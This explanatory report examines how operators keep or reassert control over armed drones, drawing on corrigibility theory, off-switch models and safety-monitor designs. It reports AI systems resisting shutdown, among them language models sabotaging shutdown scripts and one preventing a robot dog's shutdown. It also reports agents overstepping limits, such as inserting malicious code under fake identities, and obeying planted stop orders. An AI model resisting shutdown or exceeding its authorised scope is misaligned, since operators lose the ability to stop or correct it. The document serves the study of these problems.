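A government at war has an obvious reason to turn an enemy's drones around, so the fifth premise is easy to satisfy if a state directs the AI. ECHOTRIBBLE shows that the US Army wants AI agents for attacking networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an unnamed Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a defence contractor arguing for more investment in this kind of AI. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but none of these reports mentions a drone.

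Smaller groups may soon have similar tools. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer monitoring its use, so AISI's tests with the safeguards off are a better guide to those models than to a commercial service. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and it later found a narrower gap. It now thinks open-weight models may have abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

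An AI could also go after a drone because it had exceeded its instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exceeded theirs, and so did some of AISI's. Eurasia Review reports that in the test AISI shut down in July, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to get it approved, but a human maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and it found no resulting harm. Still, the agent was trying to tamper with software that other people would use, and an attacker could corrupt a fleet of drones in advance in the same way.

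An AI would seize a military drone only if the aircraft or its software were useful for whatever the AI was trying to do. This is perhaps most likely to happen during a military exercise in which an AI practises on a copy of a drone's control system and somebody has left a connection to the real one. No such accident is on record, but stray connections of this kind do occur in tests, and AI agents have used them.

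Developers say they are reducing the problem. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it acknowledges that a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested limits what such results can show.

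There is no comparable evidence for an AI with hostile aims of its own. Wijk and colleagues read the Hugging Face agents' written reasoning and found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined in because they thought it would help the group's cheating research, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. This behaviour is worrying, but the agents' goal was to get a passing score on a test.

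The hijacker's motive makes little difference to an operator whose drone has just been seized, since cutting the link works against any live hijacker, but it matters more for preventing the next attempt. Threats or a treaty might deter a government. If an AI has merely exceeded its task, its developer can end the run, provided that someone notices and the AI doesn't interfere with the shutdown.

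## When the drone's own software resists the override

An operator can also lose control of a drone that nobody has attacked. In this case, the stop order arrives and passes the authentication check, but the drone's own software does not carry it out. Cutting the link defeats a live hijacker, but here it would only remove the operator's last means of calling the drone off.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

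The best-known case of this kind is a story about a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI Test and Operations, told it at a London conference in May 2023. In the story, an AI-controlled drone was learning in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said, because the operator was keeping it from its objective. The trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

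Hamilton soon withdrew the story. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023), he told the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he "mis-spoke". He said the drone came from a thought experiment devised outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, even in simulation. He added that "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that the simulation took place and, as Demarest reports, suggested that people had taken the colonel's comments out of context. Headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base, as The War Zone noted, but the only evidence for the simulation is Hamilton's retracted remark.

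The War Zone also asked why the designers of such a drone would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could make such attacks impossible, and whether a separate kill switch would have stopped the drone. The story doesn't explain how the drone could keep attacking if it needed a human's approval to fire, another question The War Zone raised.

Killing the operator only helps a drone that is allowed to attack unless the operator objects. Designers could remove this incentive by requiring the operator to approve each attack, since the drone could not get approval from a dead operator or without a communications tower. But an enemy could then protect a target by jamming the link. The drone would also have a new incentive to get as many approvals as possible, which it might do by giving the operator misleading information.

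Critics of autonomous weapons cited the story as proof that international law must guarantee meaningful human control. Wood (2023), a philosopher who studies the ethics of war, replies in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that the imaginary drone was under human control, since a person could forbid any attack. Its goal, however, did not match its operators' intentions. Wood also argues that a simulation like Hamilton's would have been testing at its best, because developers run tests to find such faults. A drone that fired on its operator for points would fail the Pentagon's review. Wood assumes that a test would reveal the fault, which is less certain with software that can detect when it is being tested.

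### Why evading a veto can pay

Suppose the drone in Hamilton's story finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three of the attacks. The drone scores 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it ignores the vetoes. Software that only maximises the score will therefore ignore them, even without malice or a wish to survive.

Suppose the designers now deduct 50 points for killing the operator. Doing so then earns the drone 50 points, which is worse than obeying, but destroying the tower still earns 100. If the designers penalise that too, the drone still gains from any other way of avoiding a veto, such as attacking before the operator has time to answer.

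They could instead reward the drone for accepting a veto. At 5 points per veto, obeying earns 85, so evading the veto still earns more. At 15 points, obeying earns 115, but the drone can earn 150 by proposing ten terrible targets and accepting a veto on each. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that figure changes whenever the value of a target changes.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a general version of this result. They call an AI system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

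- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The paper rejects penalties as a way to stop software from resisting an override. A penalty for deception, for example, gives the system a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if it never finds one, its designers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

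Its more promising proposal, called utility indifference, keeps adjusting the reward for being stopped so that

expected value if someone presses the button = expected value if nobody does

A system built like this shuts down when someone presses the button, and it makes no effort to cause or prevent a press. But it also makes no effort to keep the button working. In the paper's example, a system writes the software for a fleet of construction machines. It won't make the machines obey a stop order if doing so takes any extra effort. A drone built on the same principle would have no reason to spend even a minute restoring a faulty command receiver.

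The other flaw is that the system can gain by causing its own shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could first build a device that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin shows tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score if nobody presses it rises to 10. The compensation for being stopped rises to match, and the system counts 10 points whichever way the coin lands. A drone with this flaw might arrange for its operator to call it off whenever a mission was going badly.

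Soares and colleagues conclude that the problem is "wide-open", but not for every machine. A simple one is easy to program to stop at the press of a button. The difficulty arises when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the person who presses it, and an autopilot that holds a heading can't do either. They add that deciding what "shut down" should mean is also hard, because a system in charge of heavy machinery might endanger bystanders by letting go of the controls at once. An aircraft in flight clearly poses this risk.

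*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving the system shutdown as a goal, so that if it ever learns how to escape human control, it switches itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system might misbehave to make people shut it down, much like the drone that proposes terrible targets. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

### A drone that is unsure of its target

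*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to keep its off switch. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what a human wants but is not certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the example drone on its coastal patrol sees a boat and puts the chance that it is a legitimate target at 0.8. Attacking a legitimate target is worth +10, and attacking a fishing boat is worth −20. If the drone attacks without asking, it can expect

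0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the drone gives up, it gets 0. If it asks an operator who never makes mistakes, the operator will approve a good attack and stop a bad one, so the drone can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is twice what it can expect from acting without asking, so it has no reason to disable a switch that only such an operator will use.

Real operators make mistakes. Suppose this one gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever kind of boat it is. Asking is then worth

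0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If the drone believes the operator is wrong more often than that, it expects to do better by attacking without asking.

The threshold falls quickly as the drone becomes more confident:

| Drone's confidence that the target is legitimate | Value of attacking at once | Value of asking | Asking is better if the operator errs less than |
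|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% of the time |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never the worse choice for the robot, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the human is fallible, the robot's willingness to defer depends on whether its own doubt outweighs the human's unreliability. The paper models human error more realistically than a fixed error rate would, since its human errs mostly when little is at stake. Its example of justified disobedience is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

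Better target recognition could therefore make a drone less likely to accept a veto. False confidence could have the same effect, because the calculation uses the drone's own estimate, and a drone that is 99 per cent sure behaves the same way whether or not that confidence is justified. Designers can't solve this by making the drone doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much doubt asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it has some doubt, but *The Off-Switch Game* shows that doubt may not be enough.

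The model also assumes that the robot can get further information only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. A drone has another source in its cameras, and it could fly closer to the boat for a better view.

A military operator might object to this whole approach on the grounds that a stop order is binding because of who gave it, even when the drone's software has better information. The robot in the off-switch game obeys a stop order because the order is good evidence about the target, so a drone that obeys for the same reason will stop obeying once its software is confident enough in its own assessment.

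### Learning from interruptions

Some software keeps learning from rewards while it works, and frequent interruptions can distort what it learns. The same year, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gave the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it receives no reward. The average reward for outdoor work falls to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner would prefer it to go out. A more capable learner might discover that it can get even more reward by disabling the shutdown button.

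Orseau and Armstrong want a robot that learns as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. When a stop order arrives, a separate rule temporarily controls the robot's actions, so the interruption is not part of the task it is learning. They prove that Q-learning, a common learning method, is already safely interruptible, because it values each action as if the best available action will follow, even if an interruption then forces a different one. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, so forced stops lower its estimates, but a simple change fixes this.

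The proofs rely on conditions that a war would not meet. The distortion disappears only in the long run, after the robot has tried every action in every situation again and again. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the robot must also be able to get from any situation to any other, which is impossible for a drone that has crashed or fired its only missiles. Because constant interruption can prevent learning, a stop order may have to fail some of the time during training, though its chance of working gradually rises towards certainty. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in an armed aircraft.

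Safe interruptibility removes a reason for the drone's software to learn to avoid the override. It assumes that the override works, and it does not protect against software that finishes training with a reason to resist.

### Stopping AI models in the middle of a task

These theories describe what an ideal reasoner would do. Researchers have also tried to stop real AI systems, mainly the large language models behind chatbots. No published test of this kind has used a military drone.

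In the largest experiment on active resistance, the research group Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026). The researchers gave each model simple problems and told it partway through that it was about to be shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere.

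That figure is the extreme, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how the results changed with the instructions. With no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the user told it that this applied even if it could not finish its task, and to 2 per cent when the user told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

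Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives before the user says anything. This surprised the researchers, because developers generally put their most important rules there. The placement may explain why 97 per cent is so much higher than Thorstad's figures for instructions from the user. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal side of interrupting AI systems, takes the finding to mean that even a firm instruction is only one of the considerations a model weighs.

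Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested whether a language model would resist shutdown while controlling a robot dog. The model saw through the dog's camera and had orders to patrol, and a red button would shut the dog down. When the model saw a person press the button, it took action to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it. With only ten physical trials, the result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the model may be no less likely to resist shutdown on the real robot than in simulation.

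The dog experiment shows that a language model can resist a stop order while it controls a physical machine, but not that the model wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for the earlier, computer-based experiments, which is that the models had two conflicting instructions and could not tell which took priority. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. With no advance warning, the model complied 7 per cent of the time. When they told it beforehand to accept a shutdown, compliance rose to 84 per cent. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, and explained how to comply, it reached 100 per cent.

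Gemini's compliance stayed at 100 per cent even when the researchers told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, which should have provoked any survival instinct. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had finished the task. Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is better evidence of accident risk than of models pursuing aims of their own. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They also found that Gemini often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so it may behave differently outside the test.

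One commenter on the post objected that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their task. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning this time, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a more capable model might find. Someone replied that the results could be explained by models resisting shutdown to finish the task at hand, without seeking to survive in general. The first commenter did not accept that this difference mattered, because a system that reasons this way about one task can do so about any other.

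The first kind of resistance is already a serious problem for an operator. A stop order that matters nearly always arrives during an unfinished task, so it creates the conflict Google DeepMind identified. Google DeepMind's explanation is still encouraging, because an army can write clear rules about which order comes first far more easily than it can remove a hidden goal. But even a thousand trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of around 0.3 per cent.

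Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about the Palisade results. They came from a single task on which nothing harmful depended, and one of the thirteen models caused most of the trouble. He also argues that theories of shutdown resistance often overlook how a request to stop can change preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad tells him to. An AI that cares at all about what people want could likewise prefer to continue a task, then prefer to stop once someone tells it to. The order also gives it evidence that continuing could be dangerous.

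Thorstad, however, is disputing the claim that AI would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thinks imperfect obedience falls far short of that. It could much more easily lead to a wrongly fired missile. An armed drone's ordinary work already involves destruction, so a stop order does not stand out as a warning of catastrophe. A 2 per cent failure rate would also be serious in a weapon.

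Thorstad also warns of a "safety tax", the performance that designers give up to make a system easier to stop. One proposed training method makes an AI indifferent to how long it keeps running. He shows that such an AI passes up chances to extend its run even when it could achieve far more with the extra time. A drone trained this way might not save fuel for a longer patrol.

Newer models do better on a different test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took records of software work in progress, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what each of seven models did next. The models could check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of cases on any set, while Qwen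 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed in 11.7 per cent on one.

Some of the failures would worry a drone's operator more than the averages do. On the set drawn from real developers' conversations, about 61 per cent of the refusals and delays came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. On the two benchmark sets, most models that failed to stop carried on working without openly refusing. One model, told to stop because it had nearly used up its computing budget, decided that it had to finish quickly before the budget ran out.

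Biyani and colleagues tested only whether a model stops after it receives a request to stop, so a model that persuaded its operator not to send one would have passed. They also blocked the commands that the models issued after the request. *The Law of Stop* makes the related point that a model's resistance has no effect until another program carries out its commands. That gives drone designers a place to intervene, for example with a safety monitor between the mission software and the controls.

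### Obeying the right person

A drone that always stops when told, no matter who controls the channel, is easy to hijack. Biyani and colleagues also measured this trade-off between obeying genuine requests to stop and ignoring false ones. In tests with no signature check, they hid a false request to stop in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response was to carry on. The table compares the results with how often the same models ignored genuine requests on the same set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

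| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, signature check available | Ignored a genuine stop, no check | Obeyed a planted stop, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

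When the models had no way to check who sent a stop request, those that obeyed genuine requests best were mostly also the easiest to fool. Gemini stopped for almost anyone. Qwen was never fooled, but it ignored nearly half of its genuine requests. DeepSeek did fairly well at both obeying genuine requests and resisting planted ones. Each model received only 32 planted requests, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Gemini and Qwen is too wide to be chance.

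With the signature check available, every model except DeepSeek ignored fewer genuine requests. Fable 5's rate fell from 23 per cent to zero, which is what one would expect of a model that rejects requests from strangers but obeys its operator. The check only helps if the software uses it, and Qwen seldom did, even though many of its refusals described the request as suspicious.

False orders can also lead a drone to ignore real ones. Suppose the earlier drone, which is 95 per cent sure of its target, has an operator who never errs, but an enemy forges a stop order with probability *f* each time the drone asks. If the drone can't tell forged orders from real ones, asking is worth 9.5 × (1 − *f*), and attacking without asking is worth 8.5. Once *f* rises above about 10 per cent, the drone expects to do better by ignoring its operator. Reliable authentication prevents this by letting the drone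 discard the forgeries.

Authentication doesn't establish that the person using a key is entitled to it. Theories of shutdown mostly take that entitlement for granted. Soares and colleagues write of "the programmers" as if their identity were never in doubt. In the off-switch game, the human at the switch is also the person whose wishes the robot serves, but in a hijacking the two are different. Orseau and Armstrong come closest to the problem. They say that the robot should not be interruptible "by anyone at any time", and they mention a digitally signed message as one way to trigger a stop. But a hijacker who controls the operator's station can sign messages too. A perfectly corrigible drone would obey the hijacker, repair its receiver to get the hijacker's orders more reliably, and not resist any changes the hijacker made to its software.

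A designer could require stronger proof for some orders than for others. A false order to hold fire usually means a missed target, while a false order to attack can kill people. It would make sense for the drone to lock its weapons on weak evidence that the order is genuine and to release them only on strong evidence, perhaps from two people with separate keys. An order to end the flight is harder to classify, because an enemy who can forge it can bring down the aircraft.

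## Whether the override can be reasserted

Reasserting an override means making it work again after it has failed. The methods range from issuing new keys to shooting the drone down, and whether one works depends on five conditions. The operator must know that control is lost. An order must be able to reach the drone. The drone must accept the order as genuine. The order must be carried out by a part of the drone that neither an intruder nor faulty software controls. All of this must happen before the drone does harm.

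### How one missing condition defeats an override

The CIA's reviewers considered the possibility that the Sentinel's operator landed it in Iran by mistake. If that happened, the link worked, the aircraft responded to commands, and the operator had plenty of time to give a different order but no reason to do so.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an electrical fault in a Predator's main control module cut off all communication. The aircraft then shut down its own engine, went into a spin and crashed near Joint Base Balad in Iraq, and its crew had no way to stop it.

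Sometimes a machine receives an order but doesn't treat it as authentic. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the AI model Fable 5 ignored genuine requests to stop only when it couldn't check who had sent them.

Palisade's robot dog had a working stop button, but the language model controlling the dog sometimes prevented the shutdown, and the robot had no part outside the model's control that could complete it.

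Time can run out well before anything visibly goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could save it. Something that approaches an obstacle at speed *v*, and can slow down at a rate of at most *a*, needs at least this much room:

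stopping distance = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

For a car braking hard from 100 miles an hour, that is about 125 metres.

The example drone on its coastal patrol can't stop in mid-air, so it has to turn. At 300 kilometres an hour and a 30-degree bank, it flies a circle with a radius of about 1.2 kilometres, so if it is heading straight for a border, it must start turning at least that far away. It flies another kilometre if the operator takes ten seconds to notice the problem and the satellite link adds a two-second delay. The operator can therefore keep the drone from crossing if the problem begins 3 kilometres from the border, but not if it begins 2 kilometres away.

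Thapa and colleagues give five criteria for judging whether AI is fit for critical infrastructure, including the delay between detecting a failure and containing it. The same measure would suit a drone, since an override that takes five minutes would come too late to stop an attack that lasts four.

### New keys and a second channel

If an intruder has stolen the key that authenticates orders, the owner can replace it, but must send the new key to the drone over a channel that the intruder cannot read or send false messages over. One solution is to give each drone a second key before it flies, use that key only to authorise changes of the first, and store it well away from the control station. An intruder who has taken over the station then loses command as soon as the change goes through, unless the intruder has also copied the second key or altered the software that checks the keys.

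New keys get the drone to accept the operator's commands again, but they don't help against a jammer. The operator needs another channel to get past jamming, such as a different satellite network on a different frequency. If that channel has its own keys, it may also work when the keys to the first channel have been stolen.

Suppose each of two channels fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both channels are down together

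0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 per cent of the time. In practice, some events disable both at once. A power cut may hit a control station that serves both channels, for example, or both may depend on the same faulty software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each channel's failures are of this kind, both are down

0.005 + (0.045 × 0.045) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often. The shared failures make up most of that figure, so making each channel a little more reliable on its own would barely improve it.

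| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels down |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| A tenth | 0.7% |
| Half | 2.6% |
| All | 5% |

An intruder who targets both channels pushes the result towards the bottom row, where the second channel adds nothing. The intruder may also make each channel fail more than 5 per cent of the time, since that figure covers only chance failures.

Backups can also be unavailable because someone has switched them off. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released* describes a large reconnaissance drone that broke up over California on 21 June 2017 after trouble with one of its navigation units. The aircraft carried two more units of another make, but Pawlyk (2018) reports in *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* that both had been switched off after take-off, and that the chief investigator found this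 had substantially contributed to the crash.

Copies of a part tend to share its design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on self-driving systems, warns that such faults are common in components that learn from data, and recommends backups that use different methods or sensors. For a drone, that favours a second channel with a different radio, a different supplier and a different computer at each end.

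### Safety monitors

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. The instructor knew what was wrong, and his orders reached the cockpit with no doubt about who had sent them, but the only person who could carry them out was unconscious.

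According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) saved him. Around the time of the third call, it calculated that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations are promoting their own work, but the saves are evidence that a machine can safely take control of an aircraft from its pilot.

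Auto-GCAS is a safety monitor, a simple system that takes over when the main controller leaves set limits. Safety monitors commonly use the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes in three parts: a high-performance controller that does the ordinary work but can't be guaranteed safe, a much simpler safe controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. In the version for small drones in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers continuously receive sensor data and calculate commands, so the safe one can take over at once.

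The hard part is switching to the backup controller at the right moment. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that the rules allow from the smaller set that is safe. A state is safe only if the backup controller, starting from there, could keep the aircraft within the rules for ever. A car that hasn't crashed but can no longer avoid crashing is in an allowed state but not a safe one. A monitor can check the aircraft's state against a set of safe states that engineers worked out in advance, or it can repeatedly simulate the escape manoeuvre and step in while the manoeuvre would still succeed. Since an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, its escape manoeuvre may end in a circle that it can fly until somebody decides what to do next.

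If the calculations are right, this protection holds whatever the main controller does. The monitor works the same way whether a bad command came from a tired pilot, a faulty neural network or a hijacker. It also meets two of the five conditions without the operator's help, because it detects the danger itself and has its own means of acting. It needs no command link and can respond in a fraction of the time a distant operator needs.

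The monitor must run somewhere the intruder can't reach. *S3A* (2012) puts the safe controller and the decision module on a separate chip that malware in the main computer can't access. The chip also monitors the main computer's behavior, so it can respond before the machine that computer controls does anything unusual.

Researchers who test such designs tend to assume that the safe controller is sound. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) compares Simplex with restarts and duplicate controllers, using one vehicle that follows another while under attack. When the gap shrinks to a set limit, the safe controller takes over, slows the follower and prevents a crash. The paper assumes that this controller is provably correct and free of faults, so it shows how much a good monitor can do but not whether engineers can always build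 one.

A monitor can enforce only the limits its designers gave it. A hijacker who keeps the example drone at a sensible height inside its patrol area breaks none of them, and could film the coast all day. False satellite signals could also give the monitor the wrong position. If that position is 20 kilometres west of the drone's real one, the monitor will enforce a boundary 20 kilometres too far east.

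Auto-GCAS also has a pilot override, according to Defence Blog. That makes sense in an F-16, where the pilot may have information that the computer lacks. On a drone, the same switch at the control station would let a hijacker turn the monitor off. A monitor that returns control as soon as the aircraft is back within limits would return it to the hijacker. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "latched" monitor that keeps control until a release condition is met. For a drone, that condition could be a message signed with a key kept somewhere other than the control station.

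### Flight termination

Flight termination gives up the aircraft to protect the people below. In 1996, Theseus, a $4.9 million research aircraft funded by NASA, went out of control at 19,000 feet during a test in California. Its operators blew it up by remote control because they feared it would leave the test area, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pilotless Aircraft Destroyed During Test Flight*.

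The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for US test ranges, requires a drone with an autopilot to have a termination system that is independent of its ordinary command link. The termination system takes priority, and nothing sent over the command link may override it or make it fail. It must have its own power supply. No single fault may disable it, so designers keep duplicate parts as far apart as they can. Its software may contain no undocumented features, and independent checkers must examine every change.

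The council also requires 95 per cent confidence that the system works at least 999 times in 1,000. To prove that by trial alone, a range would have to terminate about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure. The council instead accepts strict design rules, tests of each component, and a check of the whole system before flight.

A system like this meets three conditions, because it has its own receiver, its own check on who is calling and its own way of ending the flight. The operator still has to realise in time that something is wrong, and the wreckage needs somewhere safe to fall. The council wants a terminated drone to be unable to glide, so that it comes down inside an area already cleared of people, but a drone over a city has no such area below it.

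The test-range rules in the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) don't show what a Reaper carries in combat. They cover experimental drones and are not meant for aircraft already certified as airworthy. At least one type of combat drone has had a similar termination routine, since the Predator near Balad began one when it lost contact.

### Permission that expires

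Every method described so far depends on the drone receiving an order or breaking a limit. Designers can instead make the drone stop unless somebody keeps telling it to continue.

The simplest version is a dead man's handle. On the research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026), the motor has power only while the operator holds a switch. A separate watchdog checks for a regular signal from the control electronics. If the operator lets go or the signal stops, a relay loses power and its contact springs open, cutting the current to the motor. Software can't prevent this, because the relay needs no command to open.

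*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) applies the idea to an excavator that carries out plans from a language model. Before each movement, a gateway issues a permit that is valid for that movement only, works once, and expires. The owner can also revoke the machine's authority during the movement. A monitor checks the authority at fixed intervals, so

longest delay = time between checks + time to switch to a safe stop

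An excavator with a full bucket can't safely cut its power, so it moves smoothly into a controlled stop. Similarly, when the example drone's permission to fly runs out, it should lock its missiles and circle or return to base under the safe controller, with its engine still running.

If a drone's permission to operate expires unless the operator renews it, a jammer can't keep the drone going by blocking orders to stop. The operator can also stop renewing without knowing what has gone wrong. But an operator who has been fooled will keep renewing, and so will an intruder who has the renewal key.

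The price is a large number of abandoned missions. Suppose the drone needs a new permission every 10 minutes and each one has a 5 per cent chance of being blocked. A two-hour mission needs 12 of them, counting the one at the start, so the chance of finishing is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

Almost half the missions end early, although nobody has seized anything. Longer permissions waste fewer missions but leave a stolen drone flying for longer.

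| Permission lasts | Needed in two hours | Missions that finish | Distance a stolen drone could fly on one permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24 | 29% | 25 km |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 54% | 50 km |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 81% | 150 km |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 90% | 300 km |

A better arrangement is to send a 20-minute permission every 10 minutes, so that the drone stops only if it misses two in a row. If the losses are independent, about 97 per cent of missions finish, and a stolen drone gets no farther than 100 kilometres. However, a jammer that blocks one message will usually block the next one too, so fewer missions would finish in practice. The calculation for two channels also relies on the assumption that losses are independent.

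### Destroying the drone from outside

An owner can also destroy the drone with another weapon, even if the drone's link, key and onboard computer no longer work. The US Air Force did this to a runaway Reaper over Afghanistan in 2009. Russia apparently did it in October 2024 to an S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone the size of a fighter.

The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* describes two vapour trails near the town of Kostyantynivka, about 20 kilometres from the front line, and then a flash as a Russian Su-57 jet apparently shot down Russia's own S-70 drone. Analysts told the BBC that Russia had probably lost control of the drone, perhaps because of Ukrainian jamming. The UK Ministry of Defence also thought this was likely, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. Overt Defense's *Prototype Russian S-70 Stealthy Drone Crashes In Eastern Ukraine* (2024) reports claims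 by Russian pro-war bloggers that the drone stopped responding during a trial and that the Su-57 fired after attempts to restore control failed. Neither Russia nor Ukraine gave an official account.

If the bloggers are right, Russia first tried to regain control of its drone and had a fighter in position when that failed. Most drones fly without an escort. Suppose a fighter is 300 kilometres behind the example drone, needs 15 minutes to take off, and flies at 900 kilometres an hour. The drone gains 75 kilometres before the fighter takes off, and the fighter catches it about 52 minutes after the alarm. By then the drone has flown more than 260 kilometres.

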